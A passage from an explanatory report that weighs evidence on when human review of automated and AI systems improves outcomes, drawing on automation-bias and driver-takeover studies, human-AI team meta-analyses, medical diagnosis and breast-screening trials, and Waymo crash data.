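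Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had never had an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. When the advice was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in its advice. Telling people that a machine is less reliable than they think would therefore not have solved the problem.

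Even so, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Skitka does not give a score for the aid alone, but it made 12 errors in 100 events, so it would have scored 88 acting alone. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors, a catch rate of 47 percent, but got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong, probably in some cases because they were too slow. These effects nearly cancelled out because the aid's 12 percent error rate was close to the break-even rate, which the formula puts at about 11 percent. If the aid had been slightly more accurate and the students' rates had stayed the same, they would have scored lower than the aid alone.

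People can also become less careful when the machine is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Checking a good machine less is partly sensible, but people can cut back too far. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and its supervisor catches 60 percent of the errors, leaving 4 percent of decisions wrong. If an upgrade halves the machine's error rate to 5 percent but the supervisor then catches only 10 percent of the errors, 4.5 percent of decisions end up wrong.

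### How long drivers need to take back control

A driver who notices a problem may still not have enough time to deal with it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In almost all of them, people sat in a simulator with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals while the car drove itself. Then an alert went off or a hazard appeared, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 280 feet. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to nearly 20 seconds. The longest followed an alert that counted down from 60 seconds.

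The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
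| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Alert instead of no alert | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five studies or fewer.

Distraction delays a driver's takeover most when it occupies the hands. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels almost 140 feet farther before the driver takes over if the driver is holding a device. Drivers improve a good deal with practice, so experiments with repeated takeovers may overestimate how well ordinary drivers would do, since they might face only one such emergency in years.

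Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with three seconds before the hazard took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took 3.04. A quick takeover may therefore mean only that the driver had no choice. In another review, Radlmayr and Bengler associated longer warnings with slower but better takeovers and judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In a third, Walch and colleagues suggested ten seconds. A car can give that much warning only if it can detect a problem several hundred feet ahead at its current speed, or can keep driving safely in the meantime.

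Average takeover times are also a poor guide to crashes. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that collisions come from the few drivers who take much longer than the rest. In the pooled studies, conditions that raised the average time also made times vary more, so holding a phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average 1.33 seconds.

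Drivers can take over the controls without understanding what is happening on the road. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), drivers approached roadworks with 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds of warning. Pressing the brake pedal immediately switched off the automation and made the driver responsible for both steering and speed, so a startled stamp on the pedal would have counted as a takeover just as a considered press would. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and switched modes faster, but awareness added little to the explanation of takeover time.

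Two drivers can also take over equally fast but drive differently afterwards. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2016 study by Gold and colleagues in which a spoken task did not change takeover time but slightly affected takeover quality. Traffic in that study made takeovers slower and worse. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer, and that researchers also need to record how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to others.

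Most of this evidence concerns Level 3 driving, in which the car alerts the driver to take over. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without an alert. At Level 2, the driver may have to notice without any warning that the car is drifting towards a barrier, which takes time in addition to the time needed to act. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars.

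A remote helper starts with less information than someone in the driver's seat. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out the steps that experts expect in remote driving: the operator waits, is notified, connects to the vehicle and must assess the scene before sending any commands. According to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), distance and transmission delay make it extremely hard to judge speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. These problems matter much less if the car has already stopped. A helper who takes half a minute to work out why a stationary taxi is stuck causes a delay, but a car moving at 70 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in that time.

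### When a person and an AI decide together

In many jobs, the person has time to consider the machine's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision.

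The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Human-machine teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

That average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, though it still beat the person alone by 0.74.

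In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks, but adding a person lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time by themselves and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People asked to classify pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time by themselves and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, though their analysis did not test this explanation.

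An AI that is wrong 27 percent of the time is weak by any practical standard, yet human backup improved its results on the bird task and worsened them on the hotel review task. Brooks's generalisation therefore needs a condition about the person's skill. These experiments support adding a human backup when the machine is worse at the task than the person checking it. When the machine is better, human backup makes the results worse on average, at least if every error counts equally.

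Results also varied widely around the average, and the analysts estimated that almost 98 percent of this variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Tasks of choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks of creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though that gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Most of the AI systems in that analysis were much simpler than current ones. The losses may also have been disappearing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But the losses reappeared in a newer and much larger collection. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were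 in the earlier analysis. Teams beat unaided people by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight outlying experiments were removed.

The two analyses show that more capable AI has not eliminated the loss. They do not show that the loss has grown, because their confidence intervals overlap. In the 2026 data, teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. However, this comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance. The result still fits the earlier example in which a doctor supplies a missing fact and the machine makes the decision.

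### Remedies for inattention

In the 2024 analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference to how well teams did. One likely reason is that many confidence scores contain little information to help people decide when to check the machine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that chance improved the team's performance by about two percentage points relative to the better partner. An unreliable machine can therefore be a useful partner if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and deferral depends on the same property.

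More information on the screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. People who saw a detailed display of the steps missed small errors that had large consequences. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

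Another approach is to monitor the person's attention. The older method was to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Attention is harder to fake with eye-tracking, but an experiment with programmers suggests that this method has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. People fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

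The participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that recorded pulse and breathing. Neither reliably showed whether someone was about to miss an error. Time was more informative, since people spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others. When they fixed the error, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A camera in a car can detect when a driver's eyes are off the road, but a driver who is looking straight at a barrier without realising that the car is heading for it may still look attentive.

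Having people decide before they see the machine's answer should protect their judgement from automation bias, because they have no answer to copy yet. It also means doing the work twice. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made a system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. *Beyond Accuracy* recorded people's own answers as well as their final ones, but it compared AIs with different confidence, so it does not show whether answering first improved the result. Even if it does, the method suits reading a scan or assessing a loan application much better than driving a car, where there is rarely time for two decisions.

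Adding a second person does not necessarily help catch a machine's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss events it failed to announce. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but it did not help them notice what the aid had missed. This gap is serious because constant supervision is most needed to catch events the machine misses.

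The last remedy is to plant test errors so that there is always something to find. Vigilance research gives this some support. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and people who trained with frequent signals keep doing better when signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors that the system removes before they can do harm partly avoids this problem, though every test still takes the supervisor's time.

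It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In some of the programming tasks, the agent's code openly failed its checks. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came straight after one of these open failures, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and the second comes from only six people, but if alertness does fade that fast, test errors would have to be very frequent. The effect of feedback may last longer. Between the two halves of the session, participants saw how their first three programs had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. Some of that gain may come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

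### Long shifts and rare, grave errors

Errors in these experiments come much faster than they do in most real work. The early vigilance studies had about 30 signals an hour, and Skitka's students faced 12 errors in 67 minutes. In a Delft University simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before signalling for help, so nobody had time to become as bored as on a long motorway journey. The sessions are also too short to show the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, which takes months or years.

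These differences probably make people in the laboratory look better than they would on a long shift. Low stakes may make them look worse, since students working for course credit have less reason to concentrate than someone whose life is at risk. But high stakes can't be relied on to keep people attentive, since the wartime radar operators kept missing submarines even though lives depended on finding them.

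Rare errors are hard to study in experiments. Measuring, to within 10 percentage points, the share of errors that people catch takes about 100 errors. If a machine made a grave error once in 10,000 hours, for example, people would have to watch it for a million hours, or about 500 working years, for 100 errors to occur. Researchers can make errors more frequent, but people then catch a larger share of them than they would at the real rate.

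## Medical trials comparing doctors, AI and the two together

Hospitals see enough patients to partly overcome this problem. In Swedish breast screening, about seven in every 1,000 women are found to have cancer at the screening or within the next two years, so a trial with 100,000 women includes roughly 700 cancers that could be missed. But trials this large are rare. Most comparisons of doctors with AI use written cases where the researchers already know the answer and a mistake harms nobody.

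### Diagnosing hard cases one test at a time

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI on October 22, 2026, announced a study in the journal Science of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses written cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time. General physicians were right 36 percent of the time with access to textbooks and the internet and 22 percent without it, according to *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

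*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils that antibiotics have not helped. At each turn they can ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what a clinician could have learned from that question or test. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

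This design tests whether someone knows which facts to look for, which exam questions usually can't do because they supply all the facts at once. It also records the cost of the search. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO has a language model play five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis and one that objects to poor-value tests. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

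In the 2025 version, 21 general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience attempted 56 of the 304 cases. They were right 20 percent of the time, at an average cost of $2,963, and the best reached 41 percent. One version of MAI-DxO was right in 80 percent of all 304 cases, for about $2,400 each. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines because the published answers are online. The 2026 figure for doctors with reference materials is therefore a fairer comparison, and the AI's lead over those doctors is still large.

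None of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so their cases could not be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Hospitals would also send many of these patients to specialists, an objection Park attributes to the technology site TechCrunch. Nori and colleagues accept that their comparison with generalists is only a first approximation.

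The biggest gap in the evidence on human backup is that the 2025 version had no group of doctors working with MAI-DxO, and the results reported in 2026 compare the system only with doctors who did not have it. The monitoring formula gives an idea of how good a reviewing doctor would need to be. When a machine is right 83 percent of the time, the share of its errors that the doctor corrects must be at least about five times the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. A doctor who corrected 20 percent of the errors could wrongly change no more than about 4 percent of the correct diagnoses. General physicians who solve about a third of such cases alone might not manage that. They could still be useful if they recognised an implausible diagnosis and called a specialist instead of substituting their own.

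Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will next test the tool on triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* on KSL. The test will involve real patients, but deciding who should be seen first is a different task from diagnosing a rare disease.

### Doctors who can consult an AI

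An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did include doctors working with an AI. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use the chatbot GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

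Doctors' median score was 76 percent with the chatbot and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot alone scored 92 percent, so adding a doctor appeared to lower the score by 16 points.

Goh's trial can't separate good answers that doctors overruled from good answers they never saw, and the two problems call for different remedies. The chatbot's 92 percent score when working alone came from three runs on the six cases, using instructions that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors typed whatever they liked, and nine of the 25 who had the chatbot had used one at most once before, so some may never have got answers that good from it. The trial may also understate what doctors can gain from a chatbot, because when Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments with generative AI from many fields, people gained from it on average.

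*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions about chest X-rays and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the predictions did not reliably do so. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, the best policy was to assign nearly every case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction.

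Newer models have done well on their own with real emergency cases. In a 2026 Science study, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases and physicians did so in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The gap is much narrower than on the journal's puzzles. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), identifies the model as o1 and recommends using such systems only alongside a doctor until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. This is a reasonable precaution, but the study tested the model and the doctors separately, so it can't show that the two together are safer than either alone.

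In a study led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School, language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a patient might have (HealthDay, 2026). The list matters most early on, because it determines which tests a doctor orders. A model could therefore score well on complete case files and still be a poor guide in the first hour, when the doctor has little information.

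### When the AI gives wrong advice or withholds it

The deferral formulas assume that a doctor who is handed a case decides as if the system did not exist. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure in nine US states.

The three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own standard treatment, so every written case required three separate decisions. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. Each clinician handled three cases without the AI and then six with it, including three in which at least one prediction was doubtful.

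For the six AI cases, clinicians were randomly assigned to see either every prediction or a filtered set. When a prediction was removed, the clinician saw a message saying that the model was deferring to them. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to remove every wrong prediction. They also removed a few correct ones, about 11 percent of those withheld, because a real filter would make mistakes. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was doubtful.

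| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the doubtful predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. Withholding them eliminated nearly all the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, in patients like these, failing to treat may do more harm than treating needlessly. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would overestimate how much withholding the predictions helped.

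Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing. They had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it did not mean this, but they may not have understood. Or the causes with a score may have drawn attention away from the one without. In either case, being told that the AI has deferred would affect clinicians differently from having no AI. Their error rate, q in the deferral formula, was 38 percent without AI and 45 percent after a deferral. That difference could be due to chance, although the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant. If the difference is real, a designer who sets q to doctors' error rate without AI will defer too many cases to them.

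The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline from that baseline. It can't explain the difference between clinicians who saw doubtful predictions and those who did not, since both groups saw the cases with AI at the same stage. The filter was much better than a real one would be, because it had access to the right answers.

Wrong predictions misled some clinicians more than others, lowering accuracy by about 10 points among physicians and about 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. Clinicians who had used decision-support software at work lost nine points when they saw doubtful predictions and regained them all when the filter removed those predictions. Those who had not used it lost 12 and regained only three. This suggests that people can learn what a deferral means, but the experienced group also contained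 more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

Training in AI literacy may not be enough to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training. The review also covers a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Sánchez regards the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open.

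These experiments also measure only the harm an AI's advice can do. If wrong advice lowers doctors' scores by 12 points and right advice raises them by, say, four, the AI does more good than harm as long as it is right more than three times out of four. Many medical systems are right more often than that. To find the net effect, researchers have to let the AI make mistakes at its natural rate, with real patients.

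### One radiologist or two in breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Lancet, January 2026).

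In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University's account of the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of mammograms went to a single reader. A hundred mammograms therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45 percent, which is close to the 44.2 percent that researchers measured in the full trial.

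The table combines the final results with the detection rates that Sánchez gives for the whole trial. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
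| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the old method's. They estimated that the rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The cancer news site ecancer reported this as a 12 percent reduction. The trial supports only the weaker claim that the AI method is not much worse on this measure and may be better.

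The higher detection rate is firmer, but its value to patients is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have been noticed in the next two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, which is a hopeful sign.

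MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It gives much less evidence of what the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group in the trial relied on AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, did assess AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer. The radiologist therefore seemed to add about 6 percent to the number of cancers found, but the uncertainty around each estimate is about as large as that difference. Both arrangements met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

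The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the images without knowing the AI's result. This avoids the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found, because the radiologists could not copy an answer they had not seen. If the AI's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a conference of radiologists even if no human reader had flagged it. When the AI is added to two radiologists as a third reader, this method saves less work than MASAI's, but the combination found more cancers than the two radiologists alone.

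Screening also resembles the vigilance experiments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in Germany reading hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. When an AI sorts mammograms by risk, cancers become more common in the high-risk group, where radiologists should then catch a larger share of them. Cancers become even rarer in the low-risk group, where the single reader has less reason to look carefully. MASAI's overall results suggest that the benefit outweighed this drawback, at least with the software and radiologists in that trial.

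Germany's PRAIM study covered far more women, 463,094, and found a similar pattern in ordinary practice. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Of the women called back, 17.9 percent had cancer with AI and 14.9 percent without it. PRAIM was observational, so the women whose mammograms were read with AI may have had a different risk of cancer or different radiologists. The Swedish trial is better evidence that AI caused the gain because it was randomised, but PRAIM makes it less likely that the gain depends on trial conditions.

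*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also reports that Denmark's programme found more cancers after introducing AI, 8.2 per 1,000 compared with 7.0 before, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent and reading work fell by a third. In a Korean study where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the Korean study with the two Swedish trials but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies tested different uses of AI. In Korea it assisted a lone reader, whereas in Sweden it took over part of a second reader's work.

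### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the same video and mark possible growths as they appear. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of such software. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 40.4 percent of patients without the software and 54.8 percent with it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

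A 2025 study compared how often doctors found adenomas in examinations without AI before and after they began using it routinely. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent of patients to 22.4 percent. This fits Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer practise.

The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients might have been healthier, for example, or the doctors busier. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as an established effect. The loss may not be permanent, and it may not happen in every hospital.

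Even if the whole drop is real, it would not necessarily outweigh the benefit. Suppose the detection rate rises by nine points when the AI is on, but falls by six points when it is off because doctors have become used to it. Overall detection would still be higher than if the AI had never been introduced, as long as it is on for more than 40 percent of examinations. With a gain of 14 points, as in the first trial, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A hospital that runs the software nearly all the time would therefore do better with it, but would have a weaker backup when the software failed. The doctors could keep in practice by doing some examinations without AI, though those patients would miss out on its help.

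### When a doctor's review is worth having

Doctors can reply that written cases leave out much of their work, starting with the examination. The cases in Goh's trial already contained the history, physical findings and test results that people had collected. MAI-DxO had to query a gatekeeper for these, but the replies were in clinical language, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and describe pain in their own words. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters. He was criticising multiple-choice tests, but the cases in Microsoft's study also open with a short summary.

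Accuracy scores also leave out the work of obtaining consent. A patient may prefer to wait and see, or refuse a biopsy that would settle the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to account for discomfort, delay and the risks of tests, which their dollar costs don't fully capture. On responsibility, Sánchez contrasts the identifiable, licensed clinician who answers for a decision with AI systems, where responsibility is spread across developers, hospitals and users.

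The reply is less convincing about unusual patients if that means patients with rare diseases. The journal's cases were full of them, and general physicians did far worse on those cases than MAI-DxO did. The reply is more convincing about patients whose circumstances are missing from the file, such as the bleeding patient whose blood thinners the standard risk score leaves out. The X-ray experiment supports this, because the clinical history helped radiologists more reliably than the AI's predictions did.

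These are good reasons to keep a doctor with the patient, but most of them are not reasons to let the doctor overrule the AI at will. Being legally responsible for a decision, for example, does not make a doctor better at it. A doctor can examine the patient, discuss the options and take responsibility for the treatment while relying on a more accurate diagnosis from the AI, much as doctors already rely on laboratories.

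On accuracy alone, the case for having a doctor review the AI's work is strongest where the two are about equally good and can form their opinions separately, as in breast screening. It is also strong where the doctor knows something the AI does not. Review is likely to lower accuracy where a generalist can freely overrule a system that is right twice as often. An AI can also make a capable doctor worse by giving a wrong answer before the doctor has decided. These effects depend little on how serious the illness is, although Brooks's generalisation implies that seriousness should matter most. Apart from a few narrow uses, such as screening for diabetic eye disease, medicine keeps a doctor involved whether or not this has been shown to improve the result.

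Much also depends on what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. If the doctor's opinion replaces the AI's, the diagnosis is wrong every time the doctor overrides a correct answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, a disagreement led to a discussion among radiologists instead. A general physician who doubted MAI-DxO's answer could similarly order a confirming test or ask a specialist. A mistaken doubt would then usually cause only some delay and expense.

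## Crash and staffing records of cars with and without a driver

Hospitals nearly always keep a doctor involved, so medicine offers little evidence about machines that work alone. Robotaxi companies have taken the driver out of the car. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The totals in the table follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

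| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's total | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |

The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes. Because the count is so small, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than one crash to about nine. If the human benchmark is exact, this range implies a true reduction of between 85 and 99 percent.

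The improvement is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

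Waymo's analysts start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in each area. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make two corrections.

One correction accounts for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the analysts raise the human injury rate. A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies with automated cars to report far more. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so it may understate its advantage on those measures.

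The other correction gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some districts are much more dangerous than others. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model, which outsiders will find harder to check than a simple count.

Waymo does the analysis itself, but it publishes a list of the crashes so that other researchers can repeat the work. The comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its behaviour contributed, because police records also don't count vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other, that crash would not appear. The comparison also doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways. The figures don't count cars that block intersections without crashing, as in the San Francisco power cut.

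Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and there would be too few deaths to analyse separately. At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance.

### What outside researchers found

Kusano and colleagues (2025) set out the method in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when Waymo's total was 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections, as in the newer figures. The June 2026 results apply the method to almost five times the distance but have not been through the same review.

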